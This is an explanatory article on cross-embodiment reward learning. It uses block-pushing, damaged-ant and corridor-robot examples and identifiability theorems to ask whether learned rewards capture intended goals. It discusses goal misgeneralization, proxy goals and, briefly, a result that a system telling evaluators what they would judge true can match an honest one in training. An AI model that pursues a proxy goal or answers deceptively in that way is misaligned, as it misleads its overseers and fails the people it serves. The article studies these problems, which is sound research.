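# Cross-embodiment reward learning as a test of goal identification under changed representations

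## The question: can a task be separated from the body that performs it?

Cross-embodiment reward learning is a branch of robot learning. A program uses videos of several differently built agents performing a task to infer what counts as doing it well, then uses that inference to train another agent. An agent's embodiment, or body, is its shape, sensors, actuators and way of moving.

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple simulation in which four agents must each push three blocks into a coloured zone on a flat surface. Three agents are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a round gripper with two movable arms. The long stick can sweep up all the blocks in one pass, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move one block at a time. The learning program receives videos of three of the agents succeeding, with no record of their actions and no statement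 of the goal. The remaining agent, the held-out body, must then learn the task from whatever the program extracted from the videos.

A short stick that retraced the long stick's path would leave blocks behind. The same thing happens to the blocks in all the videos, and the program has to pick this out from much else that also recurs on screen. AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue unintended goals, has a similar difficulty. Developers want a system to pursue the goal they intended, not something that merely accompanied it in training, even if the system comes to represent the world differently. Block-pushing may be a useful small model of that problem, or the resemblance may be superficial.

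### Why a reward might transfer where movements do not

The argument for transfer uses three terms from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains agents by trial and error. A policy, often written π(a|s), gives the probability that an agent takes action a in state s. The dynamics, T(s′|s, a), give the probability that the world then moves to state s′. These probabilities depend partly on the agent's body, so the same forward push may move three blocks if the stick is long and one if it is short. A reward function, r(s, a), defines the goal of training by scoring states or actions. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected total score.

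That best policy depends on r and T together. Behaviour cloning, which copies a demonstrator's actions directly, produces a policy fitted to the demonstrator's dynamics. An engineer who has r can keep it, replace T with the new body's dynamics and run the search again. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the argument that even a change in how noisy the dynamics are may make a copied policy unusable, while the reward function stays the same. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the example of an expert who supplies routes through a city. A cloned driver repeats the expert's turns, but a learner that had inferred, say, a dislike of traffic could still find a sensible route after a bridge closed.

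Reward learning means inferring a reward function from demonstrations, preferences or other human input. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from the behaviour of an agent assumed to be pursuing it. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) defines cross-embodiment reward learning as learning a reward from videos of one or more bodies and transferring it to another with, for example, a different size, shape, set of actions or dynamics.

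Behaviour rarely determines the reward behind it. Some of the ambiguity is harmless because, for example, doubling a reward function doesn't change its best policies under any dynamics. A reward is identifiable when the evidence determines it up to differences that never affect behaviour. The ambiguity matters when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the body shown in the videos but different behaviour in another body. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators choose their actions, a reward learned under one set of dynamics has no general guarantee under another, even when the two sets of dynamics are nearly the same.

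Learned rewards can be expected to transfer only under certain conditions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task to early work on IRL, and examines when it holds. Observing experts who have the same reward under different dynamics helps to identify a transferable reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite results in which as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics resolve the ambiguity about which reward the experts have, which is the theoretical reason for showing the program several bodies.

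### Proxies and misgeneralized goals

Suppose a new employee learns the way to the canteen by following a colleague who eats there every day at noon. "Go to the canteen" and "follow the colleague" produce the same walk, so no number of ordinary lunchtimes would show which goal the employee had learned. Following the colleague is a proxy, a feature or goal that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it later. If the colleague leaves for a dentist's appointment at noon one day, that day is a proxy-distinguishing situation, because the proxy and the intended goal lead to different places.

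Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but competently pursues an unintended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, demonstrated it with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside a partner program that always took them in that order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering competently past obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, although its inputs included the penalties. Training had rewarded only the correct order, so the error did not come from a faulty reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. Shah and colleagues count only the first result as goal misgeneralization, since the second is a loss of capability.

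The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a simpler example, an agent that ignored a relocated coin and went to where the coin used to be. How an agent learns partly determines which of the available goals it picks up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of objects. The agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour, though the reward had favoured neither.

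### Three kinds of change

A representation shift is a change in how states of the world are encoded between learning a goal and applying it. The term can easily be applied to three different events.

An agent may receive new observations of the same world. If the camera moves to the other side of the arena, nearly every pixel changes, while the blocks, the zone and the laws of motion stay the same. The agent may also face new dynamics, as when the floor becomes slippery and the same push has a different result. Strictly speaking, a change of dynamics alone is not a shift of representation, because each state is still encoded the same way.

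The basic concepts in an agent's world-model may also change. This is called an ontological shift, and it means that a goal stated in the old concepts needs translating. LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical AI system built to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its best model of the world no longer has atoms among its basic objects. The common-sense fix is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but finding a general rule for such translations is an open problem. Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* gives a similar example in people, a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals, which came from that view of life, may stop making sense.

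Changing the body changes the dynamics and often the observations. Zakka and colleagues count the agent as part of the environment's dynamics, so swapping a stick for a gripper is formally a change in T. The swap also changes the observations, because their learned reward works from images in which the agent is visible. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes how the objective may stay fixed while the robot's morphology, sensing, kinematics, dynamics or action mapping changes. That list does not include the concepts that define the task, and in Zakka and colleagues' example the task still involves blocks and a zone after the gripper replaces the stick.

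The formal work on ontological shifts has the opposite gap from the robot experiments, which vary the body but hold the concepts fixed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats the agent's possible sensor inputs and motor outputs as fixed properties of its embodiment. Only the model relating them, and with it the agent's concepts, can change. The paper leaves replaced sensors and motors to later work. Evidence about one kind of change therefore does not automatically count as evidence about the other.

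### The proposed parallel

The robot experiment parallels the alignment problem. Progress on the task corresponds to the intended goal, and a cue that belongs to particular bodies corresponds to a proxy for that goal. The held-out body corresponds to deployment, when a system leaves the situations it was trained in.

A reward could score how near the agent's own body is to the zone. In videos of the long stick, this score and the number of delivered blocks would mostly rise together, since a single sweep brings the stick and the blocks to the zone at about the same time. A short stick trained on that reward could get the maximum score by moving to the zone and staying there, without delivering the blocks. The short stick is therefore a proxy-distinguishing situation for this particular wrong reward.

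The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misgeneralization, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data, from goal misspecification, in which people give it an imperfect proxy as its goal. Cross-embodiment reward learning can produce one after the other. A reward-learning program that infers "body near the zone" from correct demonstrations has misgeneralized. The new agent, the short stick, then maximises exactly the reward it received, so its error comes from misspecification. The comparison with goal misgeneralization therefore fits the program and the new agent taken together, but fits the new agent alone poorly.

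Still, learned rewards do go wrong in roughly this way, which is the first reason to take the parallel seriously. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) identifies three tasks in which rewards learned from preferences were often misaligned. These rewards appeared very close to the true reward on the training data, but agents that optimised them scored well on the learned reward and badly on the true one. Irrelevant features in the input made the problem more likely. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explicitly connects such errors to goal misgeneralization, because a spurious correlation can lead an agent to optimise for the wrong goal rather than just fail to learn one. A held-out body is an attractive check on such rewards because it can break correlations that depended on the old bodies,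 without anyone having to guess beforehand which correlations the program had learned.

The first reason for doubt is that changing the body does not break correlations that hold for every body. The most obvious of these is between time and progress. In a video of a successful demonstration, later frames are usually closer to completion, whichever agent performs the task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys a family of methods that learn from this temporal order, including one that uses demonstration time as a proxy for progress. Elapsed time alone would be an unreliable measure across bodies, since the gripper takes on average more than twice as long as the long stick. But a reward for resembling a late frame could still work with a new body, and an agent trained on it might well complete the task. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward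 may improve a policy without faithfully representing progress. Experimenters who record only whether the held-out body succeeded cannot distinguish such a reward from one that does represent progress. The videos in *XIRL* do not help either, because every demonstration succeeds, so the program never sees an attempt that runs to the end and fails.

### Separate literatures, and four questions

Most of the robotics researchers were not trying to test goal identification under changed representations. Zakka and colleagues present their work as imitation learning, and in *Robot See, Robot Do*, Zakka and Zeng (2022) say its purpose is to let robots learn by watching people, perhaps one day from YouTube videos. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2019) treats mismatches of viewpoint, embodiment and dynamics as one imitation problem. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023)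 uses the same three headings and places *XIRL* under embodiment. Mattson and colleagues are a partial exception because they write about aligning representations with human feedback, but their motivating examples are also robots that learn from human videos or from other robots. Comparing this work with goal misgeneralization and ontological shift therefore joins literatures with different aims, and a robotics result can bear on those problems even if the researchers never claimed that it did.

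To compare cases from such different places, it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. What changed between learning the goal and applying it?
2. What stayed fixed?
3. Which proxies could the change have exposed?
4. Who knew the right answer?

A wrong goal can go unnoticed if it depends on something that stays fixed when the body changes. In the block task, the target zone is in the same place for every body, so a reward for blocks at that spot in the image, whether or not the zone is there, would work as well as the intended one. Swapping bodies would never reveal the difference, but moving the zone might.

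The list of proxies has to come from the experiment's design, not its result. Success on a held-out body is evidence only against wrong goals that would have caused failure on that body. It is therefore evidence against "stay near the zone", but it may not be evidence against "look like a late frame".

The block-pushing benchmark computes the fraction of blocks in the zone at the end of each episode, so researchers can check a learned reward against it even though the learning program never sees it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse a harder case, where developers train an AI system to answer questions about facts they cannot observe. They prove that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that gives whatever answers its evaluators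 would judge true can do as well in training as an honest one, and the developers have no equivalent of the block count to check its answers against.

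## A reward learned on a healthy robot and used on a damaged one

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, to run forwards, and a learning program inferred a reward from its runs. The researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained the damaged ant on the inferred reward. As in the block-pushing benchmark, they had the true reward to check the result, but the program learned from only one body, and from numbers describing the ant's state rather than video. This simpler setting makes it possible to determine when a reward will still work after a change of body.

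### Many rewards behind one behaviour

Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Potential shaping adds a term built from Φ to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, slightly less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. In effect the agent pays Φ(s) on leaving a state and collects γΦ(s′) on arriving in the next. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

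[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

γΦ(s₁) and every later term appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ is bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also proved that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

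A program given only the expert's behaviour therefore cannot tell r from r̂, and more demonstrations from the same body won't help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much of the reward remains undetermined. They assume an expert who favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. This expert's behaviour reveals more than a perfect expert's, because how often each action is chosen indicates how much better it is than another. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 16 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 48 independent numbers for 64 unknowns.

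The 16 missing numbers are the values v(s), the total that the expert can expect from each state onwards. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of v whatsoever gives exactly one reward that fits the behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and λ measures how random the expert is. Setting v to zero everywhere leaves λ log π(a|s), which scores each action by how often the expert took it. A reward for doing what the expert did therefore always fits the demonstrations perfectly, and it is the obvious proxy for the real goal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, where the demonstrations also don't determine the reward in situations the expert never reaches.

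### A robot with crossed wires

The shaped reward r̂(s, a, s′) is harmless even in a new body, because its last terms use the state that the agent actually reached. Expressing the same reward as a function of s and a alone causes problems, because the program must then fill in the state that the old body would have reached, which makes the old dynamics part of the reward.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a world of three states. These could be a corridor, a room to its left with a charger, and a room to its right with a puddle. The true reward is 1 at the charger, −1 in the puddle and 0 in the corridor. From the corridor, a robot can send its motors the command "left" or "right", and from either room it can only return. To keep the sums simple, γ is 1 and Φ equals the true reward in each state.

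| Position | Command | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | left | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Corridor | right | 0 | 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 |
| Charger | return | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Puddle | return | −1 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 |

A round trip to the charger earns 1 under either reward, and a trip to the puddle earns −1. Suppose a botched repair crosses the wires, so that the command "left" drives the robot to the right. Under the true reward, "left" would now earn −1 per trip, so a retrained robot would switch to "right". The shaped reward still gives 1 for the command "left" and subtracts nothing for entering the puddle, so a robot retrained on it would keep driving into the puddle and receive a perfect score.

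### Two theorems about state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. The corridor robot's shaped reward is not disentangled once the set includes the dynamics with crossed wires.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which a reward learned in one world is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. Both the true reward and the learned one must depend only on the state, and the learned reward must reproduce the expert's behaviour in the training world. That world must also be decomposable, which means that all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state.

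Any error left in the learned reward must have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A state-only reward cannot vary with the action, so Φ must be equal at all the states the agent could reach next from s. The links between states extend this equality to all of them, and a constant Φ only shifts every reward by the same amount.

The corridor world is not decomposable. The two rooms are linked because the corridor leads to both, but no state leads to both a room and the corridor. A state-only reward can go wrong there. For example, if the reward is 5 for the corridor, −4 for the charger and −6 for the puddle, round trips still add up to 1 and −1, so the robot behaves as before. But if the robot is given brakes, it will park in the corridor and collect 5 at every step instead of waiting at the charger. Cao and colleagues find the same problem in any world where the agent must cycle through groups of states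 in a fixed order. Letting the agent stay put in every state removes the problem, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other.

The proof is incomplete when chance affects the outcome of actions, because it then shows only that the average of Φ over the next states must be the same for every action. For example, a rudderless boat that the wind carries from any point to any other at random is in a decomposable world, but the captain's intended destination can't be inferred from the steering. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions that cover chance. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identifying a state-only reward from one expert requires the same condition as identifying a general reward from two experts with different dynamics.

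The second theorem is the converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. For rewards of the form r(s, a), a robot with dead motors shows why. Its actions have no effect, so if the true reward depends only on state, all actions are equally good, and a reward that scores one above another is wrong. Fu and colleagues also state the theorem for rewards that depend on the next state, but that version is too broad, because r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is disentangled with respect to all dynamics and is not state-only.

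### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), Fu and colleagues' method, trains two programs against each other. One is a policy that tries to behave like the expert. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the expert's moves from the policy's. It computes the probability that a move came from the expert as

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a|s))

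where f is a function that it learns. The policy then trains on a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which is high for moves that look like the expert's, and the cycle repeats. When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π(a|s). This is the "do what the expert did" reward again.

AIRL avoids ending up with that reward by building f from two parts:

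f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, is the reward, and it depends only on the state. The second part, h, supplies the shaping. For the expert, log π(a|s) equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the expert's value function. If the world is decomposable and deterministic, the two expressions match only if g equals the true reward and h equals V, each up to a constant. The engineer then discards h and trains the new body on g. If g also depended on the action, it could include some of the shaping and therefore depend on the old dynamics.

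Fu and colleagues first tried this in small random worlds with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward, while the version that also took actions as input learned a shaped reward.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues next used two continuous tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around the left side of a wall during training and the right side during the test. The second task used the ant. They compared AIRL with GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that evaluates whole runs instead of single moves, and with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns a policy but no reusable reward. They moved the GAIL policy to the new setting unchanged. As a benchmark, they trained an agent on the true reward with TRPO, a standard RL algorithm. The scores are averages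 over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Reward sees | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | no reward transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

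The most useful comparison is between the two AIRL rows, which differ only in whether the reward took the action as an input. In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The reward that included actions had learned to favor the old route, which the wall now blocked. The transferred GAIL policy could only repeat the expert's moves, like the cloned driver after the bridge closed. The GAN-GCL rows are less informative about transfer, because that method had trouble learning even the original tasks.

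The healthy ant ran sideways, but the damaged ant, trained on the state-only reward, turned to face the direction of travel and crawled on its two hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. With every other learned reward or policy, the damaged ant failed to move forward. The state-only reward still led to a score of only 130.3, about two fifths of what the true reward achieved, so Fu and colleagues' general description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" fits the maze results better than the ant results.

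Performance on the undamaged ant did not reveal these problems. GAIL scored 1358.7 there, and AIRL with a reward that took actions as input scored 1238.6, compared with 1537.9 for the expert. A test on the original body measures imitation, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that an inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions if the aim is only to imitate. It must match them if the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants.

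### What the designers supplied

In these experiments, demonstrations from one body were enough to separate the goal from the means of reaching it. The change also exposed the expert's route and its motor commands as specific proxies for the goal.

But the researchers had ruled out those proxies by hiding actions from the reward. When they left actions in and used the same kind of demonstrations, the same algorithm learned to reward the means rather than the goal. This is less encouraging for alignment, where the worry is what a system learns when nobody has excluded the wrong answers beforehand. Hiding actions also doesn't rule out wrong goals that depend on states. The maze's goal, like the zone in the block task, never moved, so the test could not expose a reward tied to the goal's coordinates.

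The researchers also chose how to describe the state. A reward learned as a function of the healthy ant's state can score the damaged ant only if both descriptions list the same quantities in the same format, so the experiment changed the dynamics but not the representation. In the continuous tasks, the reward term was also linear, in effect a weighted sum of its inputs. The program had to find the right weights, but it did not have to discover which quantities describe the world.

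Some goals depend on how a result is reached, not just on the final state. Suppose a courier has to get a customer's signature. The form ends up signed whether the customer signs it or the courier forges the name. A reward on states can differ between these cases only if the state includes a record of who signed. Engineers can add such records, but they have to know in advance which ones will matter. Instructions such as "push gently" or "don't waste power" also concern the actions themselves. The same motor command may be gentle in a light arm and violent in a heavy one, so these goals need translating before they can be used on another body.

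The restriction can also reduce performance on the original body. Fu and colleagues ran AIRL with and without it on four standard imitation tasks that involved no transfer. The state-only version did slightly or moderately worse on three. On the fourth, Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 891.9, compared with 1839.8 for the unrestricted version and 1811.2 for the expert. The gap could arise because the true reward depends partly on actions, or because the state-only version is harder to train.

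### Attempts to loosen the conditions

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, consider the state-only assumption too strict and let the reward depend on a filtered form of the action. Their method encodes the state and the action separately and trains the codes to carry as little information as possible about the next state, which makes it harder for the discriminator to build the old dynamics into its reward. In four simulated tasks with changed dynamics, the learned rewards agreed better with the true ones than those of rival methods, and agents trained on them scored higher. However, the filter also removes information about an action's effects that the reward might need to capture the goal.

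Luo and colleagues identify a second obstacle, unrelated to shaping. By the end of training, the discriminator has spent a long time distinguishing the expert from a nearly expert policy, and it may no longer score a clumsy one accurately. This matters for transfer because a policy learning to control a new body starts out clumsy. Fu and colleagues had noticed the problem and mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds of training, while Luo and colleagues average over discriminators saved during training.

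The choice of training algorithm may also partly explain the disabled ant's low score. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) repeated the maze and ant tests and added harder mazes and an ant with legs twice as long. They learned the reward with an algorithm that uses only the policy's latest attempts, then trained the new body with one that also reuses old attempts. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five tests, while learning the reward with the second algorithm produced much worse results.

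Zhang and colleagues' theory is less convincing. They call decomposability overly restrictive and replace it with a condition on P, the table of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state. The condition is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. They show that large random worlds almost always meet it. But the corridor world also meets it, with three states and a rank of 2, and its state-only reward of 5, −4 and −6 fits the expert's behaviour but fails once the robot has brakes. The proof rules out a varying Φ only if Φ leaves the reward unchanged, and the harmful kind changes the reward without changing the behaviour.

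All these theorems assume that the expert's behaviour is known in every state, but real demonstrations cover only some states. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that leading IRL methods learn rewards that fit the demonstrations too closely and give poor guidance elsewhere. An ant crawling on its hind legs is in states well outside those a healthy ant demonstrates. AIRL's linear reward term may have helped here, because a weighted sum that favours forward movement still favours it in unfamiliar postures.

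Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, still describe reward transfer as unreliable when an agent meets a new combination of dynamics and goal. Their program learns two separate codes for its observations, one trained to stay the same when the goal changes and the other when the dynamics change. In simulation, the learned rewards transferred to new combinations with limited supervision from the target setting. The program has to learn the division that AIRL's designers made by hand, so it needs examples in which the goal and the dynamics vary.

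## How many different bodies does it take to pin down a goal?

AIRL could separate the goal from the means of reaching it because its designers did not let the reward depend on actions. Another approach is to leave the reward unrestricted and observe several experts with the same reward but different bodies. Two experts are enough to identify the goal under favourable conditions, but some wrong goals cannot be ruled out however many experts are observed.

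### Two experts with the same reward

A single expert's behaviour leaves the value v(s) of every state undetermined. Economists know the problem from dynamic discrete choice, which studies what people's successive decisions reveal about their preferences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial trades. An economist assessing its effects has to know what traders want, because their present behaviour is adapted to a market without the tax.

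A second expert with the same reward and different dynamics supplies a second formula for that reward. Rolland and colleagues set the two formulas equal:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′)

Both policies and both dynamics are known, so the only unknowns are the values v₁ and v₂. Each combination of state and action gives one equation, so 16 states and 4 actions give 64 equations for 32 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. The reward is identifiable up to this constant if and only if the table of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is the number of linearly independent equations, which would have to be 31 in this example.

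Each body has its own family of errors that its expert's behaviour cannot reveal. Under this condition, two bodies are "sufficiently different" if their families share only constants.

Two bodies may not differ enough to pin down a goal, as the corridor robot shows. Suppose the program watches an expert drive the robot before and after the botched repair. The expert reaches the charger with the command "left" before the repair and "right" after it, which rules out a reward for the command "left". But the reward of 5 for the corridor, −4 for the charger and −6 for the puddle fits both times, because the repair does not change the total reward for a round trip. The rank for these two robots is 4, one short of the 5 required. An expert driving a third robot, one with brakes, would rule out this reward by waiting at the charger.

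In larger worlds, a modest difference between experts can be enough. Rolland and colleagues generated random dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions, and the condition held in all 100 trials. They also tested a grid of 100 squares on which a move sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring square. They could recover the reward from two experts whose moves were randomised in this way 20% and 40% of the time, or from two experts with the same dynamics but different discount factors. The reward included penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. A reward that depends only on the state could not have represented those penalties, so a second expert can make AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards unnecessary.

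### What no expert can influence

Suppose a delivery robot's state includes the weather. A bonus of 10 for every sunny hour raises the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change any expert's behaviour. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. They prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant. This holds even if each expert operates in a different climate and the weather affects everything else the robot does. The proof adds a separate constant to the reward for each value of the variable.

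The sunshine bonus is harmless as long as no robot can change the weather. In a grid with random winds, Rolland and colleagues found that adding experts beyond the fourth revealed nothing more about the reward, which remained unidentified. They suspect this limit of four is related to the number of wind directions. An agent trained on the learned reward still behaved optimally under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

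A reward learned from two bodies is certain to work in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third body would not have narrowed the reward down any further. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that Ng and Russell had two motives for IRL: modelling how people and animals learn, and building agents that behave successfully. A reward that transfers without being fully identified is enough for building such agents, but it leaves open what the expert values.

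### When the evidence is imperfect

The rank condition assumes that the program knows each expert's policy exactly, but from a finite set of demonstrations it can only find a reward under which the experts look nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define transfer with a margin of error. A learned reward r̂ is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, for every T in the set,

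J_T(r, π*) − J_T(r, π̂) ≤ ε

Here r is the true reward, π* is the best policy for r under T, and π̂ is the best policy for r̂ under T. J_T(r, π) is the total true reward that policy π earns, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The theory uses this bonus to model experts who sometimes take worse actions. An agent trained on r̂ may thus fall short of the best possible result by at most ε under any dynamics in the set.

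Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a small example that the rank condition cannot guarantee this. The example has a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. Under the first dynamics, the next state is bad with probability 0.75 whatever the expert does. Under the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, the experts' choices hardly matter, so they act almost at random. A reward with the sign reversed then explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true one. Under new dynamics in which actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward tries to leave the good state.

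The paper replaces the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Suppose each expert's behaviour narrows the possible rewards to a line, and the true reward lies where the two lines cross. Imperfect evidence blurs each line into a band. If the lines cross at right angles, the bands overlap only near the true reward, but if they are almost parallel, the overlap is long and thin and includes rewards far from the true one. With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces, which always share the direction of constant rewards. The angle θ is the smallest angle between these spaces after setting that shared direction aside.

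The main theorem says that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then the reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics on the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the guaranteed margin about four times worse. The constants can also make the guarantee very weak. For the usual model of a randomly erring expert, with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the bound is 4¹², or about 17 million. The bound covers the worst case, so actual transfer may be much better.

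In their experiment, two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two experts' dynamics differ more and increased θ. The learned rewards were then closer to the true reward and transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with shuffled commands, much like the crossed wires.

A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to dynamics close to the expert's own. Similarity between bodies therefore helps with transfer, even though it makes the reward harder to identify from two experts.

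### Choosing which body to watch

Demonstrations take effort to collect, and some bodies reveal more about the goal than others. Villin and colleagues (2026) let the program choose the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features given to the program in advance, such as the number of blocks in the zone and the agent's nearness to it, so the program has to find the weights.

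Some changes to the reward weights leave the best behaviour under given dynamics unchanged, so no number of demonstrations under those dynamics can detect them. The directions perpendicular to all such changes form the identifiable subspace of the dynamics. Suppose the reward has two features, and in one body they always have equal values. Demonstrations in that body can determine the sum of the weights but not each weight, so the identifiable subspace is a line in the plane of possible weights. If demonstrations in a second body determine the difference between the weights, the two bodies together determine both weights. Their joint identifiable subspace, which is the span of their separate subspaces, is the whole plane.

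The method starts with a warm-up phase, in which the program requests demonstrations from each available body in turn because its reward estimate is still too rough to show which body would be most informative. Once the estimate is good enough, the program calculates how much a demonstration from each body would reveal about the weights that are still uncertain. It requests a demonstration from the most informative body, updates the estimate and repeats the calculation.

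Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds the loss in the worst of the available bodies is at most Õ(1/n), so doubling the number of rounds halves the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent directions the bodies reveal together, not on the number of bodies. Fifty near-identical bodies would lengthen the warm-up but not slow later progress.

For a body outside the available set, the bound has a second term, which measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new body depends on directions that none of the available bodies reveals. Reducing this term requires a different set of bodies, not more demonstrations. The identifiable subspaces do not depend on the true reward, so an experimenter who knows the features and can simulate the bodies could calculate which directions remain hidden before recording any demonstrations.

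The researchers tested the method in random worlds with 20 states and 5 actions. The program could choose among 10 dynamics and saw 100 demonstrations. In one kind of set, the dynamics all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were much more distinctive than the rest. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
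|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning from one dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

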